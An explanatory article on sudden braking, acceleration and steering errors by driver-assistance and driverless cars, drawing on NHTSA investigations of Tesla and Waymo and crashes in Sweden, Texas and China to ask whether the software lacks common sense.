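# Sudden unexpected manoeuvres by self-driving and driver-assistance systems, and what they show about common-sense reasoning

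## How the systems drive, and what counts as an unexpected manoeuvre

Driving automation is software that steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle for sustained periods. Carmakers sell it to assist human drivers, and companies such as the American robotaxi operator Waymo use it to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Most of these journeys pass without incident, but occasionally a car brakes hard on an empty road, turns into an oncoming lane or drives into floodwater. Some of these events have led to investigations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator responsible for vehicle defects and recalls. These events have also started an argument about whether the software lacks common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and rules that lets a person act sensibly in an unfamiliar situation. To judge that argument, readers need to know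 roughly how the software drives, who is responsible for watching it, and what a regulator's file can establish.

### Who is driving

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, always). The scale comes from ISO and SAE International (2021), in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a joint work of the international standards body and an association of vehicle engineers. Level 2 and Level 4 matter most for sudden manoeuvres. NHTSA uses the same scale in its rules on crash reporting, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains short definitions of each level. At Level 2, driver assistance, the software can control steering and speed together, but the human driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. At Level 4, an automated driving system, the software does all the driving within set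 limits, and any people on board are passengers. (Level 3 lies in between: the software drives in some conditions, and a person must take over when it requests this.)

The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature. It also describes the role each party is meant to play, whatever they do in practice. ISO and SAE give the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control manages the speed. That person still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. SAE (2022) explains in a chart for the public that people who use driver assistance are still driving, whether or not they are touching the pedals.

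At Level 2, the driver is responsible, including for obeying traffic law. This holds for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. But drivers can only exercise that responsibility if they have time to act. When NHTSA opened a case on the system in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), its investigators set out to learn whether some of the software's actions are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision".

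At Level 4, no supervising driver is there to take over or be held responsible. The system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, which means bringing the car to a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The company running the fleet answers to police and emergency services. State law and the courts determine who pays damages after a driverless crash.

Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels. It brakes briefly when a collision looks likely, even when a person is doing all the driving. NHTSA treats complaints about it separately from complaints about driver assistance.

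### One second on the road

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 mph, or about 13 metres a second, when a woman steps out from behind a parked delivery van 25 metres ahead.

The software first identifies what is around the car, a step called perception. It converts sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and confidence score. For example, it may list a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace, with 90% confidence. A single reading may be noise, so software commonly compares several in a row before treating an object as real. This filters out false alarms but takes a fraction of a second.

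The software then predicts several paths each object might take over the next few seconds and assigns a probability to each path. For example, it might estimate a 70% chance that the woman waits at the edge of the van and a 30% chance that she keeps walking.

Planning then chooses the car's own path. The software generates candidates (carry on, brake gently, brake hard, move over) and scores each for collision risk, traffic rules, comfort and progress. In the simplest version, braking wins when

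*p* × *C* > *B*

where *p* is the probability of a collision if the car carries on, *C* is the cost the engineers assign to a collision and *B* is the cost they assign to a hard stop. If they rate a collision as 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, the car brakes whenever *p* exceeds one in a thousand. A lower ratio would give passengers a smoother ride and pedestrians a thinner margin.

A controller turns the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure, and the cycle repeats many times a second. If the car starts braking firmly after three tenths of a second, it slows to about 19 mph by the end of that second and stops roughly eight metres short of the woman.

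Each stage works from the output of the stage before it, so errors can carry forward. If perception mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the car will brake for nothing even if prediction and planning work as designed. If perception is right but prediction underestimates the chance that the woman will keep walking, the car drives on. A bystander who sees only the car's movement usually can't tell which stage failed.

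An end-to-end system replaces these stages with one large neural network, which takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering and speed commands. Engineers train it on large amounts of recorded driving, adjusting its internal values until its output resembles good driving. Nobody writes the list of objects or sets the ratio of *C* to *B* by hand. Details that a list of objects would leave out, such as the direction of a pedestrian's glance, can still affect the path. However, after a bad manoeuvre, it is harder to tell a failure of perception from a failure of planning, because there may be no intermediate record of which objects the network detected. Some designs are hybrids, with a network that also produces object lists.

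### Sensors, maps and limits

Cameras capture colour, lettering and signal lights, but software has to infer distance from the image, which glare or darkness degrades. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed directly, even in fog, but gives only a coarse outline of an object. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a detailed three-dimensional shape, but it costs more and loses some range in heavy rain or fog. Companies disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed a long case about sudden braking, mentions the change.

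Many driverless cars also carry a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and signals, which they compare with what their sensors detect. Roadworks can make this map out of date overnight.

Every Level 4 system has operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain": the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it may drive. A city-centre taxi service, for instance, might exclude snow. When a Level 4 car reaches the edge of its limits, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Edge cases, the situations for which nobody built, trained or tested the system, can still occur within these limits, because something new can appear even on a permitted street on a dry afternoon.

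Driverless cars can also request remote assistance from staff who answer questions or suggest a path. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that encounters an odd arrangement of cones. The software sends a question about which lane the cones close, a worker checks the live camera feeds and replies, and the software uses or rejects the answer. In more complex cases, the worker can draw a suggested path. Nobody watches each car continuously, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles.

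Companies differ on what such staff may do. US Senator Edward Markey asked several of them about this in February 2026. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only advise. Tesla wrote in a letter in the same collection that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of that February had never used it outside training.

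Remote assistance has little effect on the first second of a sudden manoeuvre. An answer takes several seconds to arrive, and Waymo states explicitly in its letter that the service isn't meant to prevent imminent collisions. The software also has to flag something as doubtful before it asks for help, so it sends no request if the perception system classifies the road as clear.

### Defining the manoeuvre

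An unexpected manoeuvre is a braking, acceleration, steering or driving-on action that the software commands and that an attentive driver would not have foreseen or chosen. The definition includes driving on because holding a steady speed towards a flooded dip is as much a command as a swerve. The manoeuvre need not cause a crash or break a law. At Level 4, where no driver is present, the test is what an attentive person would have done in the car's place. Applying it takes judgement, and reasonable people will sometimes differ. The definition excludes abrupt but correct actions, such as a hard stop for a child, which may startle the person in the driver's seat but which they would also have chosen once they saw the child.

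A mechanical or electrical fault does not count as an unexpected manoeuvre. Quartz (2026) reported on the end of an NHTSA case about some 376,000 Teslas that could lose power steering assistance because of voltage irregularities and stress on circuit boards. The steering became heavy, but no driving software had chosen a path. Tesla fixed the problem with a remote software update, so a software fix does not prove that driving software caused the failure. ISO and SAE similarly define a system failure as a malfunction, such as a broken camera, and exclude brief lapses of a driver-assistance feature that come from the limits of its design. Under that definition, software that misreads the image from a working camera shows a design limit rather than a system failure.

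A surge caused by a driver pressing the accelerator by mistake is a different case, because the car responded to the driver's input, even if the result surprised the driver. In 2023 a petitioner asked for a recall of every Tesla built since 2013, arguing that the cars' controls make people more likely to press the wrong pedal (NHTSA, 2026). The agency closed the petition in March 2026. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency found no evidence of a defect and that the data showed cars responding as intended.

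Unexpected manoeuvres fall into four kinds, which an invented example of each makes plain:

- Reacting to a hazard that is not there: on a clear motorway, a car brakes hard at the shadow of a bridge.
- Missing a hazard that is there: a car runs at full speed into a pale trailer lying across its lane under a pale sky.
- Noticing a hazard and driving on: a car's sensors register water over the road, and the car slows a little and drives in.
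- Stopping where stopping is itself dangerous: a car reaches a confusing row of cones and halts on a railway crossing.

"Noticing" a hazard means only that it appears in the software's own records. A car that missed the water and a car that registered it look much the same to a bystander, so telling them apart requires the recorded data. The difference matters because better sensors might fix a missed hazard but would not help a planner that gives too little weight to a hazard already detected. The ISO and SAE definition of a minimal risk condition allows a car to stop in its current lane, so a car can stop as its designers intended and still end up in a dangerous place.

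### From complaint to recall query

Much of the public evidence about these events comes from NHTSA's files. *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes the agency's set process, which starts with complaints from owners, more than 6,000 a month on average. Staff read them alongside other material, including the reports that companies must file on some crashes. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints and opened only 37 new investigations.

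No set number of complaints triggers one. Staff weigh how often a problem occurs, how badly it could hurt someone, and whether the driver would get any warning. In the agency's published example of a risk grid, a danger that could kill and gives little warning reaches the top risk rating at the second-lowest of five frequency levels, while a problem that causes only minor injuries never reaches it, however common it is. This helps explain how a great many complaints about braking, none involving a crash, could end without a recall.

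The formal steps then run as follows:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators define the alleged defect, demand data from the manufacturer and judge whether the evidence points to an unreasonable risk.
2. If they need more, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which can involve vehicle tests and data from rival manufacturers. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes this as the stage that typically precedes a potential recall.
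3. In a recall, the manufacturer reports a safety defect and offers a free remedy, which for driving software is often an update. Manufacturers usually do this before NHTSA makes any formal finding, though the agency can order a recall.
4. If there are doubts about whether the remedy works, NHTSA can open a recall query.

NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation, 18 months for an engineering analysis and eight months for a recall query. In practice, investigations can take much longer. The preliminary evaluation of Tesla's sudden braking ran from February 2022 to June 2026, so how long a case has been open is a poor guide to how serious it is.

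Tesla's older driver-assistance package, Autopilot, went through this sequence. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and reviewed 956 crashes. Investigators set aside about half, some because there was too little data and some because another driver was at fault. In the rest, they found that Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention were too weak for how much of the driving it did. Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars in December 2023. NHTSA closed the analysis the following April because of that recall, and at the same time opened a recall query on whether the remedy was adequate.

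A recall may not fix the problem it was meant to address. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software update meant to prevent them.

NHTSA closes cases for different reasons. It closed the Autopilot analysis because the manufacturer had acted. Insurance Journal reported that the agency closed a case on a Tesla feature for moving the car remotely because incidents were rare and mild and Tesla had issued software updates. NHTSA closed the braking case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", and added that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The agency may return to any of these cases if new evidence appears. Its legal test is whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk,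 and investigators can decide that without establishing why the software acted as it did.

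## Sudden braking and sudden acceleration with nothing in the way

Some owners complain that their cars brake hard on open roads, and others say their cars suddenly accelerate in car parks. NHTSA's files point to different causes for the two problems. The braking occurred only while Tesla's driving features were running, and Tesla changed its software to reduce it. In every acceleration crash for which investigators had usable data, the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

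### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is the popular name for what happens when software suddenly slows a car though nothing in the lane requires it. NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla in February 2022, after a run of complaints that began the previous November. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and included Full Self-Driving, Autopilot and a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead.

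The case did not cover automatic emergency braking, which gives a visible and audible warning when it activates. Emergency braking can also activate by mistake, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 69 complaints about this from a separate investigation. According to NHTSA, the slowing that Tesla owners reported did not happen when the driving features were off, which is the best reason for attributing it to the driving software.

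The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many owners mentioned sunshine and shadows across the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowing. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA found no collisions.

Engineers express braking as a share of *g*, the acceleration of a falling object, which is 9.8 metres per second squared. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is 0.15 *g*, about what a driver uses to slow for a distant red light. Losing 20 mph in one second is 0.91 *g*, close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. The middle of the speed and time ranges, 15 mph over two seconds, gives 0.34 *g*, which is firm enough to throw a handbag off the seat but well short of an emergency stop.

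The main danger of sudden braking is being hit from behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 70 mph and the front one slows by 15 mph over two seconds, then holds its new speed. If the driver behind does nothing for three seconds, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. A driver who was following two seconds behind started with 63 metres and still has about 50, but one who was following half a second behind has only about two metres left.

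On May 25, 2026, a self-driving electric bus in Gothenburg, Sweden, braked abruptly and a tram ran into the back of it, an hour after the bus first took passengers, according to electrive's *Autonomous e-bus by Karsan collides with tram in Gothenburg* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The bus had been running in the city since the end of March and had a driver on board who could take control, Brussels Signal (2026) reports. Its operators knew about the hazard, because a notice on the bus warned other traffic to keep its distance in case of sharp braking, according to Gadget Review's *Sweden’s Autonomous Bus Lasted Exactly One Passenger Trip Before Tram Collision*. But a tram takes longer to stop than a bus and can't steer around one.

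Origo's *Első tesztnapján máris balesetet okozott egy önvezető busz* gives no reason for the sudden braking, so the bus may have been responding to something real. The collision is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of abrupt stops than of phantom braking. Sweden's transport agency later revoked the trial's permit because it judged that known traffic risks remained unresolved, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026).

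### What the complaint counts measure

By the time NHTSA closed the Tesla case on June 29, 2026, it had received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had recorded 25,731 reports. After removing duplicates, the agency counted about 25,900 incidents, fewer than one in 20 of which had been reported to it directly.

The closing document also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, but doesn't make clear which reports the count covers. If it covers all of them, those cars averaged about seven reports each, and more than 99% of the cars in the investigation had none. That would suggest the problem depended on particular cars, roads or drivers, rather than being a fault that every owner met equally often.

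Complaints to NHTSA rose with publicity. The agency had received 99 by the end of 2021 and 314 by the day it opened the case, so nearly three quarters of the final total came afterwards. NHTSA observed that the complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. Owners who have read about phantom braking know what to call it and where to report it. Because so many incidents had been reported only to Tesla, publicity could have multiplied NHTSA's count without any change in how the cars drove.

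The complaints could still be true, and Tesla's much larger count suggests that NHTSA had heard about too few incidents. Tesla had also switched to cameras alone a few months before the complaints began to climb, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data fitted that change. The switch could plausibly have led to more false braking, because a shadow returns no radar echo, so radar could have helped correct software that mistook a shadow for an obstacle. But radar also produces false alarms, since its coarse outlines make an overhead bridge hard to tell from a stopped lorry, and NHTSA did not name the switch as the cause.

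The later fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. In February and March 2022 Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected slowing. Owners reported 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have worked, but fading press interest would also have reduced the count, and so would owners getting used to the problem or no longer using the features. A rate per mile driven with the features on would help separate these explanations, but the closing document doesn't include one.

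NHTSA closed the case without a recall. It judged the hazard to be low because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

### False alarms and misses

Engineers could almost eliminate phantom braking by making the software slower to brake, but the car would then hit more real obstacles.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the software checks the road ahead ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle once in every million checks. A million checks take about 28 hours of driving, so someone who drives an hour a day would experience needless braking about once a month. If 695,000 such cars each drove for an hour a day, they would brake needlessly about 25,000 times a day in total.

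Engineers choose how high the confidence score for an obstacle must be before the car brakes. The figures in this table are also invented, but engineers working on real systems face the same kind of choice.

| Confidence needed to brake | False alarms per million checks | Driving time between needless brakings | Real obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2.8 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 1 | 28 hours | 5 in 10,000 |
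| 95% | 0.1 | 278 hours | 30 in 10,000 |

Drivers see far more false alarms than misses, because real obstacles are rare. If hard braking is needed once in 1,000 hours, a car set at 80% brakes needlessly about 36 times for each time it has good reason to. Its owner could fairly call it jumpy, but if engineers rate a collision as 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, as in the earlier planner example, 36 needless stops are far better than one collision.

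The calculation changes when a needless stop can cause a crash of its own. The cost of stopping, *B*, then has two parts:

*B* = *b* + *q* × *R*

where *b* is the discomfort and delay, *q* is the probability that the vehicle behind hits the car, and *R* is the cost of that collision. On an empty road *q* is close to zero. Suppose instead that one stop in 100 leads to a rear-end collision, and that such a collision is a tenth as bad as hitting the obstacle ahead. The cost of stopping then doubles, and the car should demand twice as high a probability of a collision ahead before it brakes hard. A threshold that is cautious on an empty road can be reckless in front of a tram.

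Comparing several readings in a row helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because a shadow that resembles an obstacle in one camera image usually resembles one in the next. With independent errors, requiring two readings to agree would cut the rate of false alarms from one in a million to one in a million million. Each extra reading also takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 70 mph travels about three metres. A different kind of sensor can help more, since few things cause false readings in a camera and a radar at once, but engineers must still decide what the car should do when the two disagree.

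Owners' complaints don't establish whether the software lacks common sense. A car that brakes for a shadow may lack the everyday knowledge that shadows are harmless. But owners would make the same complaints if the software classified nearly every shadow correctly and a few readings, out of many millions, crossed the threshold for braking. The complaints also don't measure the opposite error, failing to respond to a real hazard, which NHTSA has examined separately in crashes involving glare and dust.

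### Sudden acceleration

Anyone may petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency grants or denies the petition after a technical review. Between January 2021 and December 2026, it denied three petitions about unintended acceleration in Teslas. Each petition covered cars built as far back as 2013.

Brian Sparks, a Californian investment adviser, filed the earliest petition in December 2019. He argued that the number of complaints indicated a severe fault throughout Tesla's range, and he eventually cited 232 of them, including 203 crashes. KTVU's *US safety agency rejects petition to recall Tesla vehicles* reports that Sparks was betting on a fall in Tesla's share price when he filed. He denied that this was his motive, said he had acted because an acquaintance had experienced the problem, and accepted the agency's decision.

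NHTSA's *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2021) gives the reasons for that answer. Investigators reviewed 217 crashes and set six aside as unrelated. The other 211 all happened where a driver would normally be braking, and 86% happened in car parks, driveways and similar tight spaces. The agency also had recorded data or video from the car for 118 of the 217 crashes.

In 97% of the unintended-acceleration crashes with log data, the accelerator pedal reached at least 85% of its travel. In 90% nobody braked, and in the rest the braking began less than a second before impact. The logs would look like this if drivers meant to brake, pressed the accelerator by mistake and pushed harder as the car surged.

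About half the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car. NHTSA treated this as part of the pattern, and unfamiliar controls could well make mistakes more likely. But Tesla's fleet was growing fast, so many of its drivers were new. The figure would be more informative if compared with the share of all Tesla driving done by people in their first six months.

A crash in May 2019 shows how far a driver's honest account can differ from the record. A Model 3 hit the stone front of its owner's house. The driver remembered stopping to wait for the garage door to open, and then the car shooting forward. On the video, the car never stops and the garage doors stay shut. According to the log, the accelerator pedal went from zero to 88% in about a second while the car was turning into the driveway at roughly 5 mph. The pedal came back up 0.9 seconds before impact, and the brake went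 on about half a second later, too late to prevent the crash.

### Could the electronics be at fault?

Ronald Belt, whose paper Sparks added to his petition, argued in 2020 that a faulty brake-light switch had caused the driveway crash by making the brake pedal behave like an accelerator. He relied on data from the car's crash recorder that appeared to show the car slowing down when it was speeding up, because Tesla's reporting software had swapped the plus and minus signs. Belt's explanation was wrong, and speed and motor readings in the same report contradicted it. Tesla later corrected the software error.

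In an earlier paper, Belt proposed that a failing motor-speed sensor could raise the signal from the accelerator because the two shared a power supply. NHTSA found that the sensor and the accelerator had separate voltage regulators. It also found that Belt had reconstructed his data from a telephone description of another driver's log.

In one of Sparks's cases, a parked Model S moved down a driveway three times in half an hour with nobody inside to press a pedal. The log showed that the car was off and its motors were applying no force. The driveway was steep enough, and the fresh snow slippery enough, for the car to slide down with its rear wheels locked.

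The log and the crash recorder both store the pedal position reported by the car's electronics, not the movement of the driver's foot. If an electrical fault produced the same signal as a pedal press, both would probably record a press, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the driver pressed the pedal than it seems.

NHTSA based its answer on the design of the accelerator pedal, which has two independent sensors. The voltage from one rises half as steeply as the voltage from the other. A separate processor compares the two signals, and the car cuts motor power if they don't match. A stray voltage would therefore have to shift both signals in the right proportion to register as a press of the pedal. In one car whose pedal sensor broke during a crash, motor power fell to zero within 0.04 seconds of the car detecting the fault. The brakes are a separate hydraulic system, and nobody had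 proposed a single fault that would both drive the motors and disable the brakes. Together with where and when the crashes happened, this makes it much more likely that drivers pressed the wrong pedal, though the agency had no data for 99 of the 217 crashes.

A new petition revived the electronic theory in 2023. It asked NHTSA to reconsider its decision, arguing that intermittent heavy demand on the cars' 12-volt supply might have caused some or all of the crashes (NHTSA, *Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, 2023). The idea is somewhat plausible at first, because electric power steering draws the most current in slow, tight turns, and many of the crashes happened in such turns. Its supporters would still have to explain how a dip in voltage gets past the checks on the pedal.

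NHTSA denied this petition on December 4, 2026. AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026) names Belt as the petitioner and gives figures from the agency's closing summary: 336 complaints, with 250 crashes or fires, 94 injuries and three deaths. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* quotes the summary at length. The agency found no basis for connecting the 12-volt theory with the reported incidents and judged driver error to be the likely cause. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) points out that the widely quoted figure of 2.2 million is the number of cars the petition covered, not of complaints or defects. NHTSA has promised a fuller notice of its reasons. Until it appears, outsiders can't judge how thoroughly the agency tested the theory.

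### Could the design invite the mistake?

The petition that NHTSA denied in March 2026 came from Costas Lakafossis, who blamed pedal errors on the cars' controls. In many electric cars, easing off the accelerator slows the car strongly because the motors turn its movement back into electricity, so drivers can keep a foot on that pedal for most of a journey. Lakafossis argued that this slowing can feel like braking, so a driver who suddenly needs to stop may fall back on an old habit and push harder on the pedal underfoot, which is the accelerator.

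He had investigated a crash in Greece whose driver admitted to parking without using the brake pedal. He proposed a software lock that would require the driver to press the brake before the car could stop fully and go into reverse. He compared it to the lock that makes drivers of automatic cars press the brake before setting off.

The notice of denial in the Federal Register (2026) reports that 64 models from 21 manufacturers slow in this way. Investigators found only a handful of collisions that might fit Lakafossis's argument, and no evidence that the proposed lock would have prevented them. The small number of collisions is stronger evidence against his argument than the number of models. If many carmakers use the same design, Tesla isn't unusual, but the design could still add risk in all of their cars. Testing that would require comparing pedal errors in cars with and without the design.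 His petition also blamed certain Autopilot features, but the agency analysed only cars that people were driving themselves.

### When the software is on

Drivers can press the wrong pedal while driver assistance is running, and these cases are the easiest to misread. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. It was, but preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, show that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026). The same override lets drivers cancel phantom braking.

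A report of a sudden movement therefore doesn't by itself show that software commanded it, even when the software was on. Investigators need the pedal positions, the speed and the software's commands on one timeline. In the Texas crash, a form that recorded only whether Full Self-Driving was engaged would have pointed to the wrong cause.

The three denied petitions concerned pedals, motors and electronics, so the denials do not clear Tesla's driving software. In one of the six crashes that NHTSA set aside in 2021, a Tesla under cruise control stopped behind another car at a red light and then moved unexpectedly. The agency classed the crash as unrelated to unintended acceleration and left it out of the pedal analysis.

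## Driver assistance that steers into oncoming lanes, red lights and obstacles

Drivers could cancel phantom braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA found no collisions from it. Other complaints about driver assistance are more serious, because the software drives the car towards a danger and the driver has to intervene. Most of the public evidence comes from two open NHTSA cases on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In both, the agency is examining whether drivers have enough time to intervene.

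### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened the first case, PE25012, on October 7, 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. By then it had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic law with FSD on, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Of the 58 reports, 44 were owners' complaints, and the rest came from press coverage and the crash reports that companies must file.

Many of the reports concern red lights. Some owners said their cars set off before the light changed or didn't stop fully, and others said the car's screen showed the wrong signal. In six crashes, four of which caused injuries, the car entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles.

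Some of the cars appear to have stopped completely and then moved off while the light was still red. The software might have detected the red light, then responded to a green arrow meant for the next lane. Or it might have stopped for a car in front and never detected the red light.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action at that junction. The repeated failures suggest that something specific to the junction caused them, such as the position of the lights or an error in stored map data. That would be a narrower fault than a general inability to handle red lights, though other junctions may share the same cause.

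A similar number of reports describe cars heading into oncoming traffic. The cars entered the opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines on a straight road, or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. Fewer reports describe cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

By December 3, 2025, the total had risen to 80: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four press reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Complaints alone rose from 44 to 62 in eight weeks, though publicity about the investigation may have prompted some of them, as it seems to have done with phantom braking. Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compares the 62 complaints with the 58 incidents counted in October, which makes the rise look small because the October figure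 also included crash and press reports.

The case has also covered railway crossings from the start. A group of US senators including Richard Blumenthal had called for an investigation in September 2025 because near-collisions were increasing, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). There is less evidence about crossings than about junctions. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to identify every incident at a crossing, but it has not published vehicle data showing whether the driver or the system was in control in the near misses.

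NHTSA gave Tesla until February 23, 2026 to reply. The news site Electrek reported in March that the case was still open, and the agency does not appear to have publicly announced an upgrade or closure since. If the case is still a preliminary evaluation, it has passed the agency's eight-month target.

### How much time a supervisor has

At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the brake travels 30 metres before the car starts to slow. Hard braking, at 0.7 *g*, takes another 30 metres. To stop at a red light, the driver therefore has to start reacting at least 60 metres before the line.

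Drivers know whether they intend to stop, but someone supervising the software has to predict what it will do. The first sign that it will run a red light may be that the car hasn't started to brake. The harder the car normally brakes, the later that sign appears. The table shows this for a car approaching a red light at 45 mph.

| Car's usual braking | Distance from the line where it normally starts | Time left to realise it isn't stopping |
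|---|---|---|
| Gentle (0.2 *g*) | 103 metres | 2.2 seconds |
| Moderate (0.3 *g*) | 69 metres | 0.5 seconds |
| Firm (0.4 *g*) | 52 metres | None: the driver should have reacted 0.4 seconds earlier |

So a car that habitually brakes late and hard can leave even an attentive driver no time to intervene, even if it stops correctly almost every time. The driver could brake early whenever there was doubt, but would then interrupt many stops that the car was about to make anyway. This is the trade-off between false alarms and misses again, except that here the driver has to decide how much doubt justifies braking.

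A swerve across the centre line leaves the driver even less time. A car in the middle of a typical American lane has less than a metre between its side and the line. If it moves sideways at one metre a second, it crosses the line in under a second, before a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has begun to correct it. If it and an oncoming car are both travelling at 45 mph, the gap between them shrinks by 60 metres in those 1.5 seconds.

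A driver can more easily correct a car that pulls away at a red light. A car that accelerates briskly from rest travels only a little over two metres in 1.5 seconds, and hard braking stops it within another metre, so at most junctions an attentive driver could stop it before it reached the crossing traffic. But a driver waiting at a light has good reason to expect nothing to happen, and may be looking elsewhere.

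All these figures are for a driver who is watching the road and needs no time to decide between braking and steering. Real cases also depend on what the car displayed and when. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It must cover what the software detected, planned and displayed, and what the driver did. Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately.

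### Glare, dust and fog

The second case concerns crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crash reports, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the case covered 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the agency's findings.

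When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, this software either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

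Tesla began work on an improved version on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis suggests that the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

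A person driving into low sun may also fail to see a lorry ahead, but most people know when they can't see, and slow down. Software that treats a washed-out image as an empty road will keep its speed. The poor-visibility crashes are therefore better evidence of a lack of common sense than a missed lorry alone would be. The fault may still be narrower than a lack of common sense, because the software might reliably slow down when it detects glare but often fail to detect it.

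NHTSA wrote to Tesla again on July 2, 2026. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggested that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. The agency asked why a 2024 update had changed the poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers are more likely to miss a quieter warning, though it may annoy them less often.

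Investigators also asked about software changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether these had affected how often the software missed real hazards. By reducing this phantom braking, Tesla might also have made its cars slower to respond to hazards they could barely detect, though NHTSA hasn't said that this happened. Tesla's reply was due on August 12, but outsiders may learn little from it, because nearly all the documents then on the agency's page for the case were redacted or carried redaction requests, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

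### Who was in control?

Companies and reporters often ask whether driver assistance was on at the moment of a crash, but a fatal crash in China shows that the answer can explain little.

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on a motorway in Anhui province while Xiaomi's driver-assistance system steered. Repairs had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into another lane. The software warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h. All three people on board died. They were university students on their way to a civil service exam, according to Gizmochina (2025). The car was the base model, which has no lidar.

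The driver was in control at impact, according to Xiaomi's data, but the software had been driving for 17 minutes before the warning and had brought the car to the roadworks at full speed. According to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, the driver took over within a second of the warning, and the car crashed three seconds later.

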